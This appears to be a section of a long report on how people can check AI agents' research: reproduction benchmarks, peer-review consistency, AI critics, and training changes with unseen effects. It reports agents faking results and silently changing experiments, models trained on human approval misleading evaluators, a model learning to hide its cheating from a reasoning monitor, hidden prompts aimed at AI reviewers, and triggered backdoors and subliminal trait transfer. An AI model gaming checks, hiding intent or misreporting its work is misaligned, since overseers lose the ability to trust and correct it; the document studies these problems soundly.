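Two older benchmarks measured how well AI agents reproduce published results. Zachary Siegel and colleagues at Princeton published one of them, CORE-Bench, in 2024, with 270 tasks from 90 papers. The agent had to get a paper's code running and answer questions about the output. At the hardest level, the best agent completed 21 per cent of the tasks.

By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 95 per cent. Anthropic reported that its first score was 42 per cent, partly because the grading was faulty. The grading program had rejected 96.12, for instance, because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. So agents can now do most re-runs of this kind, though someone first had to check the grading program.

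OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch, without seeing the original code. The best model scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41 per cent after 48 hours of work. The model scores are now out of date, but the human result still shows that rebuilding an experiment can take nearly as much work as the original, apart from having the idea.

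Someone also has to judge whether a reproduction is faithful. For PaperBench, OpenAI and the papers' authors wrote 8,316 requirements, more than 400 per paper, and each paper's list took an expert several full days. Running an agent on a paper for 12 hours cost roughly $400, and grading the result with an AI cost about $66, a sixth as much, not counting the expert's time. A company could reuse a list for many attempts at the same paper, but a new proposal needs a new list.

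### Code that runs but does something else

A program can run without errors but carry out a different experiment from the one in the paper. In ResearchCodeBench, a set of 212 programming tasks from recent papers, the best model solved 37.3 per cent. Kong and colleagues report that 58.6 per cent of the errors were in code that ran but implemented the wrong algorithm. If that share applies to the best model, about half of its programs that ran implemented the wrong algorithm. *ReproAgent* (2026) lists typical cases, such as using a generic training loop instead of the paper's algorithm or changing the formula for the training error.

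*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's attempts to reproduce 30 published machine-learning experiments. The code ran in 93 per cent of the attempts, but only 13 of the 30 (43 per cent) were free of shortcuts. In 16, the agent stopped before finishing the required experiments, and in six it changed the set-up without saying so, for example by training for less time. In five it dropped the method itself. In one of those five, the text-generating part of a system failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up matching strings. The scores matched the paper's, although the agent had trained nothing.

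The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the failures with a framework they had built themselves. One of their categories also includes trivial faults, such as storing a correct result under the wrong name. When they switched off the framework's comparison of numbers, its average quality score fell only 0.7 points from 44.2, but it fell 5.5 points when they switched off the check on the experiment's logic.

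*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether an AI system can find these mismatches by reading the paper and the code. It contains 92 real mismatches, taken from reproduction reports and from complaints that users had posted about published code, and 543 that GPT-5 inserted into other projects. It excludes ordinary bugs and trivial details, so every case changes the method, the experiment or the mathematics. In one case, the paper describes scaling a layer of the model by a learned number, but the code first squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1.

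The best of the 22 models tested found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7 per cent), so a paper with a single mismatch is more likely than not to pass unnoticed. Newer models may do better. In a closer study of 20 papers, 95 per cent of the mismatches that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but it found only 41 per cent of the 129 known mismatches. A report that lists no mismatches is therefore weak evidence that a paper has none.

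The models did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. This is a serious weakness for sign-off, because an undisclosed change to a training recipe is this kind of mismatch. A checker knows what to look for in the code when the proposal mentions a step, but has to notice an omitted step among thousands of lines that no proposal would describe.

### From "it reproduces" to "it is true"

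Shen and colleagues audited the 96 repositories by hand, with AI models suggesting possible issues, and found at least one mismatch between report and code in 28 of them. The reported numbers reproduced for 33 repositories. Eight of those 33 contained a mismatch, compared with 20 of the other 63.

The researchers' own tool, ReAgent, also compared each report with its code without running anything. Its published accuracy implies that it flagged 39 repositories, 23 of them correctly, and missed five others that it should have flagged.

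| Rule for approving a repository | Approved | Approved despite a mismatch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 96 | 28 | 29% |
| Approve if the numbers reproduce | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| Approve if ReAgent finds no mismatch | 57 | 5 | 9% |

In this sample, requiring the numbers to reproduce barely lowered the share of approved repositories with a mismatch between code and report. It also excluded 43 repositories without a mismatch, many of which merely had missing files or broken scripts. Comparing the code with the report worked much better and caught seven of the eight mismatches that had survived a successful re-run. The numbers are small and come from a single research system. The study also counts a repository as sound if both the AI models and the human auditors overlooked its mismatch. An older tool in the same test missed no mismatches, but only because it flagged 94 of the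 96 repositories, so a miss rate means little without the number of false alarms.

These figures cover only mismatches between what the report describes and what the code does. An experiment can also match its description and still support a false conclusion. Suppose the coding benchmark in the recipe example has 500 questions, and its scoring script marks an answer as correct if the program produces no error message, so blank answers count as correct. The new recipe rewards short answers, so the new model leaves ten more questions blank and gains two points. The reviewer will get the same two-point gain when she re-runs the experiment, and more seeds won't help because the fault favours the new model every time. An engineer who writes a new scoring script from the benchmark's description would probably notice the fault.

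A re-run also repeats any leak of test questions, because the reviewer trains on the same data as the agent. Seven of the 96 repositories had a leak of this general type, in which test questions or answers influenced the training, the tuning or the choice of seed. A rebuild may also repeat the leak if both versions use a public dataset that contains the questions.

A weak baseline is harder to detect, because every number in the comparison may be correct. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers by three coding agents and found that all three tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. Re-running the experiments only repeats the same comparison, so only a reviewer who knows the field will ask for a newer baseline. The share of papers with too few experiments to support their claims ranged from 26 per cent for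 Claude Code to 82 per cent for Kimi Code.

### Confirming a gain at full scale

An agent usually tests its idea on a small model, but the company using the agent wants to know how the change will affect a large one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually detailed costs for V3, a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Training took 2.788 million processor-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. This excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

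If the agent tests a change to V3's main training run on one processor for one hour, the test costs $2 per recipe. Confirming the result once at full scale costs about 2.8 million times as much. Small gains may also take dozens of runs to distinguish from noise, and 32 full-scale runs of the new recipe would cost about $178 million.

To test a change to post-training, such as the reward for short answers, the company can reuse the model from the main run. V3's post-training took about 5,000 processor-hours, or $10,000, so 32 runs would cost $320,000, which a large company could afford for an important change. Post-training has since become more expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, so 32 runs of it would cost about $9.4 million. Whether a person can confirm a proposal at full scale therefore depends heavily on which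 stage of training it changes.

A small-scale test can mislead because recipes differ in how much they gain from extra computing. Suppose the old recipe's error is 10/N^0.30 and the new recipe's error is 8/N^0.25, where N is the number of processor-hours. The new recipe has the lower error only below about 87 processor-hours.

| Processor-hours | Error, old recipe | Error, new recipe | New recipe compared with old |
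|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20% lower |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 10% lower |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 1% higher |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 13% higher |

The new recipe clearly wins the one-hour test but loses at any scale above about 87 hours. This can happen when a change helps a model use limited data better, because such a change helps less when data are plentiful.

Real experiments also show reversals. In four of the 30 attempts by Yu and colleagues, a published method lost its claimed advantage because the agent ran it at too small a scale. One of these methods was U-Net, a design for analysing images, which did worse than simpler designs in small runs. A reviewer who relied on such a test would have rejected a good method. In Wen and colleagues' production trial, by contrast, a gain seen at small scale almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues' methods did carry over to somewhat larger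 models.

Testing at two sizes gives much better evidence than testing at one and can cost very little. In the example, runs of one hour and ten hours for both recipes would cost $44 in total and show the new recipe's lead halving. The reviewer could then refuse to extrapolate, or ask for a run of 100 hours. The method works only if the trend is smooth, and she can't know that it stays smooth up to a model that costs a million times more to train.

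### What a reviewer can sign

No company can do all of this for every proposal. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes the constraint as a ratio, the work needed to check everything divided by the work that reviewers can do. If 100 proposals arrive each week, each takes eight hours to check, and the reviewers have 200 hours, the ratio is 4 and they can check a quarter. In the paper's model, reviewers judge the rest by appearance, an imperfect guide to quality, and producers put less effort into being right as the share judged this way grows.

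The reviewer can sign a stronger statement about a proposal after a more thorough check. After a re-run, she can state that these scripts, with these data and settings, give a coding score two points higher. If she has also compared the scripts with the proposal, she can add that she found no undescribed change, though this is only as reliable as her ability to find one. After a rebuild, she can say that the described change produces the gain by itself. After robustness tests, she can name the seeds, benchmarks and model sizes for which the gain held.

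For "no loss elsewhere", she can sign only for the tests that somebody has run.

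## How well human reviewers catch errors in research and code

Repeating an experiment is often too expensive, so most research is checked only by someone reading the paper or the code and giving an opinion. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions. Leike concluded that reviewers get a lot of information for roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper.

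### Two committees for each paper

The 77 per cent comes from an experiment by the organisers of the 2021 conference, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The organisers chose 10 per cent of the submissions at random and gave each one to two committees that did not know about each other. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees reached the same decision on 679 and different decisions on the other 203.

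Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of papers. If both had chosen by lottery at that rate, they would have accepted the same 5.2 per cent of papers (0.227²) and rejected the same 59.8 per cent (0.773²), so they would have agreed on 65 per cent. The reviewers' judgement raised agreement by 12 points, about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

| NeurIPS 2021 | Real committees | Two lotteries with the same acceptance rates |
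|---|---|---|
| Same decision to accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Same decision on whether to highlight a paper | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Highlighted papers that the other committee did not highlight | 88.9% | 96.9% |

The other committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers and accepted 14.9 per cent of the rejected ones.

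Leike also wrote that committees agreed 94 per cent of the time on accepting the papers they rated good enough for a talk or a "spotlight". This is probably the figure in the table's third row, which counts all 882 papers. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. The agreement is high because both committees left nearly every paper off, and choosing papers at random would have produced about as much agreement. Of the 54 selections, the other committee rejected 26 outright.

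He compared the NeurIPS figures favourably with the 70 to 80 per cent agreement among people who rate AI answers for OpenAI. If those raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree half the time by chance. Their 70 to 80 per cent would then be 40 to 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is better than the NeurIPS committees managed.

The 77 per cent also counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the committees agreed on 73 per cent of papers, compared with 61 per cent expected by chance, so the gap stays at about 12 points.

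An earlier experiment gave nearly the same result. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, re-examined the 2014 conference, which they had organised. Two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9 per cent), and each would have accepted only about half of the papers the other chose. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates second committees to estimate the noise in a different conference's reviews from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation reproduces the 2021 NeurIPS figure.

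Leike's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. A committee learns something about a paper from twelve hours of reviewing, but not enough for anyone to rely on a single acceptance.

### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed the chairs of each committee what the other had written and received replies about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48 per cent of the replies, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

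Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. Reviewers can reasonably differ about whether a paper is important, so the NeurIPS experiments probably understate how well the same reviewers would agree on whether it is correct.

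Cortes and Lawrence point out that reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. They had no list of right decisions to compare with, so they used citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers that they could trace to another publication, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for sign-off, whose main purpose is to stop bad proposals, but a widely cited paper can still be wrong.

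Having a second committee review the same papers also helps estimate how much the first one misses, even when nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Each set therefore caught about 13 per cent of the papers the other flagged. If every paper had a definite right answer and the two sets worked independently, each would have missed about 87 per cent of the papers that deserved a flag. The real miss rate was presumably lower, because the reviewers also disagreed about what deserves a flag.

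A company could use the same method for AI proposals by having two reviewers check a sample separately, then counting how many of the flaws confirmed by one reviewer were also found by the other. This will overestimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch if some flaws are hard for everybody to find, because both reviewers will miss those flaws and they will not be counted.

### Counting planted errors

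Medical journals have several times measured how many errors reviewers miss by inserting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal a fictitious manuscript with ten major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who responded missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. That year Fiona Godlee and colleagues also tested reviewers for the *BMJ* with a paper that had eight weaknesses. The 221 who replied found two on average, and 16 per cent found none. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 per paper, and training made little difference.

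A single reviewer in these studies caught roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the serious errors. That was often enough to keep the reviewer from recommending acceptance, and only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers recommended accepting the paper. A reviewer with a 30 per cent chance of catching each error will catch at least one of nine about 96 per cent of the time, but will miss the error 70 per cent of the time if there is only one. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it 34 per cent of the time, and probably more often in practice, since some errors are hard for all three to catch.

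The case of a single error is more relevant to proposals from a capable agent, because an agent that makes nine serious mistakes in one proposal is easy to stop, and developers will presumably fix it quickly.

Code reviewers do not seem to do much better. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application with seven known ones. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real holes also reported more false ones. Access to the code and data doesn't solve the problem either. The human-only teams in Brodeur and colleagues' reproduction trial had both and still missed most of the known coding errors.

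These reviewers had limited time and little at stake. An engineer approving a change to her own company's main model has stronger reasons to be careful, and she can run tests. The studies show how well competent people catch errors when they read carefully for a few hours, which is roughly the time a sign-off process can spend on an ordinary proposal.

### More work, same reviewers

AI is increasing the amount of work to check. In a study of 802 developers that He and colleagues published in July 2026, AI use was associated with about twice as many pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). If reviewers' total hours stay the same, each pull request gets about half as much attention. Conference reviewers also have more to check. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) reports that submissions to the main NeurIPS programme rose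 from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. At Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper, the time needed to review them rose from about 114,000 to 259,000 hours.

Scientists who use AI in their work report that checking its output takes a noticeable part of the time it saves them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* lists among its research. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of the respondents who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the savings on checking. In an OpenAI survey of 251 scientists, described in UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, about 45 per cent said that they had to spend time checking or correcting the model's answers, and that this limited its usefulness. OpenAI's report was not peer reviewed,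 and its respondents had applied for free access to the company's models.

These figures support Leike's view as far as time is concerned. If AI saves a scientist eight hours a week and she spends three of them checking its work, she is still five hours ahead, so checking takes her less time than doing the work herself. But the surveys measured how long people spend checking, not how many errors they find.

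Many of the checks that researchers run on AI-written scientific code are shallow. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts about 500 researchers' accounts of how they check such code.

| Method of checking | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Run the code and see whether it works | 52.8% |
| Inspect the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Look at a plot of the results | 16.2% |
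| Compare with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ask the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |

A program can run without crashing and still carry out a different experiment from the one intended. Comparing its output with a known result would often catch this. Few surveyed researchers mention doing so, though they may check more than they report.

Experts who know a problem well can still be demanding judges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from NeurIPS papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the judges were unusually well prepared because they had already worked on the same questions. Few reviewers have that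 advantage when an agent proposes something new.

Achim's paper presents a mathematical model of what happens to reviewing when research becomes easy to produce. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. When ambitious-looking work is hard to produce, weak researchers don't imitate strong ones, so appearance is a useful sign of quality. As AI makes such work easier to produce, imitation becomes worthwhile and reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. Beyond some point the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor can observe quality directly, however, easier production never reduces verified knowledge. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the contrast between proposals with a trustworthy score and proposals that a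 person has to judge by reading.

### Work trained to win approval

The flaws discussed so far were either accidental or planted by researchers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes the flaws in its work harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people approve of.

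The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers: answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. Some of the trained models' programs passed the simple tests that an evaluator would think of but failed the full set, and they were harder to read.

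Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The measured increases are smaller than the one in the earlier approval calculation, but they are large enough to make an acceptable check a poor one. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the results may not apply to a careful engineer who has an afternoon to check the work.

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 60 per cent of the cheating when it saw only the stronger model's actions, and 95 per cent when it could also read the model's written reasoning. The researchers then penalised the stronger model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The stronger model learned to keep cheating without stating its intention in its reasoning.

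Authors can adapt to reviewers in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They describe manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors used repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to raise a paper's rating without improving its evidence. They warn that a fixed test of an AI reviewer can overstate its reliability once authors can query it and adjust to it.

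### What AI critics add

If reviewers miss most errors on their own, an AI critic could find the errors for them. Leike relied on this argument, which has some theoretical support from Christiano's observation that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Leike's figure of 50 per cent more flaws comes from a 2022 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries for human evaluators. The critiques also helped with summaries that the researchers had asked people to make misleading.

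The same project measured how often the model could recognise a flawed answer without being able to identify the flaw. Leike found this gap surprisingly small but worried that it didn't shrink as the models grew. A critic model with a large gap would recognise bad proposals without giving the reviewer specific flaws to confirm.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find them. CriticGPT caught about 85 per cent of the inserted bugs, while qualified people paid to review the code caught about 25 per cent. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

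Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether critics can help people who know less than the AI systems they judge. Human judges answered questions about a story they could not read, and without help they were right about 60 per cent of the time. When two AI debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted from it, the judges were right 88 per cent of the time. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, they were right 78 per cent of the time. Judges therefore did better with opposing debaters than with one adviser, at least when the answer depended on a passage that a debater could quote.

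AI critics have also found errors in published machine-learning research. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that don't match the text. In papers that had passed human review at NeurIPS, it reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper for 2021 and 5.9 for 2025. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, though many were presumably minor.

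### False alarms and missed flaws

A critic helps less when more of its reports are wrong. In the Bianchi study, 83 per cent of the reported mistakes were real, so an expert had to read about 1.2 reports to find a real one. Models did much worse on SPOT, a 2025 test by Guijin Son and colleagues. It contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of these errors, and only 6 per cent of its reports matched one.

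| | Share of reports that are real | Reports read per real error | Time, at 20 minutes per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective mistakes (Bianchi) | 83% | 1.2 | 24 minutes |
| Errors that led to corrections (SPOT) | 6% | 16 | 5.5 hours |

SPOT counts a report as false if it doesn't match an error on the list, so some of these reports may describe real errors that nobody had noticed. The best-scoring model, OpenAI's o3, is also old now. But the comparison illustrates a difference between the two tasks. A reader can tell that a formula is wrong from the formula itself, whereas an error that invalidates a paper may lie in how the researchers designed the study.

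FLAWS, a test from late 2025 by Sarina Xi and colleagues, falls between the two. It consists of 713 published papers, into each of which an AI system inserted an error that undermined one of the main claims. GPT-5, the best of five models, located the error in 39 per cent of cases when it could name ten suspicious passages. Zong and Zhang cite SPOT and FLAWS to support their judgement that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. Newer models may well do better, but a company can't assume that a checker's miss rate has fallen without measuring it.

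A reviewer who uses an AI critic also has to know when to believe it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people working with AI did not always do better than the people or the AI alone. In Brodeur and colleagues' trial, the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than the human-only teams, perhaps because they spent time on ChatGPT's suggestions instead of reading the code. A better critic could instead tempt reviewers to approve code without reading it. If the critic catches 85 per cent of bugs and reports none in a particular program, a reviewer who approves the program without looking will miss any bugs that belong to the other 15 per cent.

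As a partial remedy, Zong and Zhang suggest that reviewers write down their own assessment before they see anyone else's, since experiments in other fields have shown that seeing others' opinions changes people's judgements without making them more accurate. A reviewer of an AI proposal would first record the flaws she found and then read the critic's list. This takes some time, but it lets the company measure her catch rate separately from the critic's.

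AI reviews are already used at scale, including in a large pilot at AAAI-26, another AI conference. Wang and colleagues caution that helpful or human-like reviews are not evidence that the evaluation is reliable. A review can help an author improve a paper and still miss a flaw that should have led to its rejection.

### Rebuilding the author's reasoning

One argument against Leike's principle is that reviewers have to reconstruct an author's reasoning to check a paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes an author as having in mind a network of claims, along with the evidence for each, the assumptions behind them and the ways they depend on each other. Writing the paper turns this network into linear prose, which leaves out obvious assumptions and replaces dependencies with phrases like "it follows that". To find out whether the claims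 hold, every reviewer has to rebuild the network by looking for the evidence for each claim, guessing the missing assumptions and testing whether each step follows.

Ma applies this to validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can often form a first opinion about novelty or importance from the abstract and her knowledge of the field. Checking validity is slower, and it matters most for sign-off.

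The argument shows that thorough checking takes much longer than the three hours a reviewer usually spends. It doesn't show that checking takes as long as producing the research, because the researcher also had to find the idea that worked. Suppose a researcher spends 800 hours on ideas that fail, 60 working out the one that succeeds, and 140 on the final experiments and the writing. A reviewer who reconstructs the successful idea from the paper may need 60 hours. That is 20 times as long as an ordinary review, but only 6 per cent of the researcher's 1,000 hours.

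When an AI agent does the work, the 800 hours of failed ideas may shrink to an afternoon of computing while the reviewer still needs her 60 hours, so checking can take longer than producing. Ma adds that an author may have skipped the reasoning and let an AI system write prose that only looks like an argument. The reviewer then tries to reconstruct reasoning that never existed, and she may need a long time to be sure it isn't there.

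A reviewer can check some results without following the reasoning behind them, for example with a held-out test or a machine-checked proof. She can also reject an argument without rebuilding all of it if a critic shows her one broken step. But to approve a claim that rests on a chain of judgements, she has to rebuild the whole argument. An example is the claim that a change is safe because a certain set of experiments would have revealed any harm.

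Ma proposes that authors publish the network along with the paper. His prototype, which he calls a blueprint, records claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items and marks which items support or contradict which others. Writing a blueprint takes the author extra time but saves time for each reader. If it takes ten hours to write and saves each reader three, it saves time overall once four people have read it.

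For the training recipe, a blueprint would connect "no loss elsewhere" to the company's standard tests through an explicit assumption that those tests cover every behaviour that matters. The reviewer could see at once where the claim is weak. But an agent writing the blueprint can leave out an assumption, either by mistake or because reviewers more readily approve blueprints with fewer doubtful items. The reviewer would then have to rebuild that part of the argument herself to notice the omission.

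Ma also argues that better AI won't remove the imbalance, since somebody still has to check each paper separately. This argument is convincing for human reviewers but less so for AI checkers, which a company can also run on every paper. At present, the errors these checkers miss are a bigger problem than the price of running them.

### Flaws above the reviewer's skill

Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires knowing where the errors are. In the medical studies, the researchers inserted the errors themselves. SPOT contains errors that people eventually noticed and corrected, and Bianchi's experts could confirm a mistake only if they understood it. The catch rates therefore exclude flaws that no human expert understands.

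Khan's experiment comes closer to testing a judge who is weaker than the system she judges, but its judges were weaker because they lacked information, not ability. Once a debater quoted the right sentence of the story, an ordinary reader could understand it. A reviewer of an advanced training method might have all the code and logs, hear a critic correctly explain the flaw, and still be unable to tell whether the explanation is right.

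To estimate how well its senior researchers would catch errors made by a more skilled AI agent, a company could use less skilled reviewers as stand-ins. The senior researchers would plant flaws that they understand well, and reviewers with ten, five and one years of experience would look for them, with and without an AI critic. If the catch rate falls slowly as the skill gap widens, the company has some reason to expect human review to stay useful for a while after agents overtake the reviewers. If the newest reviewers accept most of the flawed work even after a critic explains the flaws, the company should expect its senior researchers to do the same with an agent that is as far ahead of them. This comparison assumes that the gap between a beginner and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a much stronger AI system, which nobody can test without another way to find out which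 of the system's proposals were flawed.

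## Training changes whose effects the usual tests missed

The reviewers in the last section looked for mistakes in a paper or a program, but a harmful change to a model's training may contain none. The code can be correct and the data easy to read, and the harm may appear in behaviour that nobody connected with the change. In 2025 researchers deliberately produced several such cases, so we can compare what a reviewer would have read with what the model did afterwards.

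### Insecure code

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were malicious, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

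The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

A security engineer reading the exercises would probably have noticed the holes and might have rejected the data because of them, but she is unlikely to have predicted that training on it would make the model broadly misaligned. When Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of several possible results would be, they rated the actual one very surprising. The engineer would also have struggled to tell this dataset from a harmless one. In a control experiment, the answers were just as insecure but the users asked for insecure code to use in a security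 class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

A coding benchmark would not have shown the effect, but asking eight ordinary questions many times did, at almost no expense. The same questions would have missed a variant in which the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase, because the resulting model gave malicious answers when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise.

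Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and again found misalignment, with the largest increase (23 percentage points) on a test of deception. They then trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. The effect may therefore be fairly uncommon, but a reviewer who relies on small trial runs could miss it. An agent that tried the insecure code on a small model would probably have reported no side effects, and a single run on a medium-sized model might or might not have shown any. The size at which misalignment appears also depends on the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found it in a model with 32 billion parameters trained on risky financial advice.

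Misalignment also tends to appear late in training. In one run, Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. Stopping early therefore works well, preserving 93 per cent of the task on average across the seven affected runs. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and the researchers found it by testing for misalignment throughout training. The coding score alone would not have shown when to stop, because it was still rising.

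Training data that looks harmless can still cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry questions from an online forum, once with the highest-voted answers and once with the lowest-voted ones. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. A reviewer would have had no objection to the highest-voted answers. Part of the effect may be ordinary forgetting, with new training weakening some of the model's earlier safety training. Other researchers think the model adopts a character that fits the new examples. Neither explanation yet lets a reviewer predict from a dataset how a model will behave after training. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between test questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, but they needed scores from the fine-tuned models to build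 the predictor.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Unlike insecure code, the training data in a case that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 contained nothing a person could object to. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

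A reviewer of this dataset would have seen thousands of rows of three-digit numbers. The AI classifiers that the researchers tried could not find the trait in them either. But asking the student or the teacher about animals reveals it at once. A reviewer should therefore examine the model that wrote the data as well as the data. This matters because AI companies often train one model on another's output.

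Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer between models that began training from different random starting weights, and gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Later work has complicated the rule a reviewer might draw from this, which is to forbid training on the output of a related model with unknown traits.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The trait passed to the student only with some sizes of add-on, and not at all when the researchers retrained the whole model. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about animals when tested with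 the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was 9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Its fragility also makes it easier to miss, because a reviewer who tested the student without the training system prompt would have seen almost no effect.

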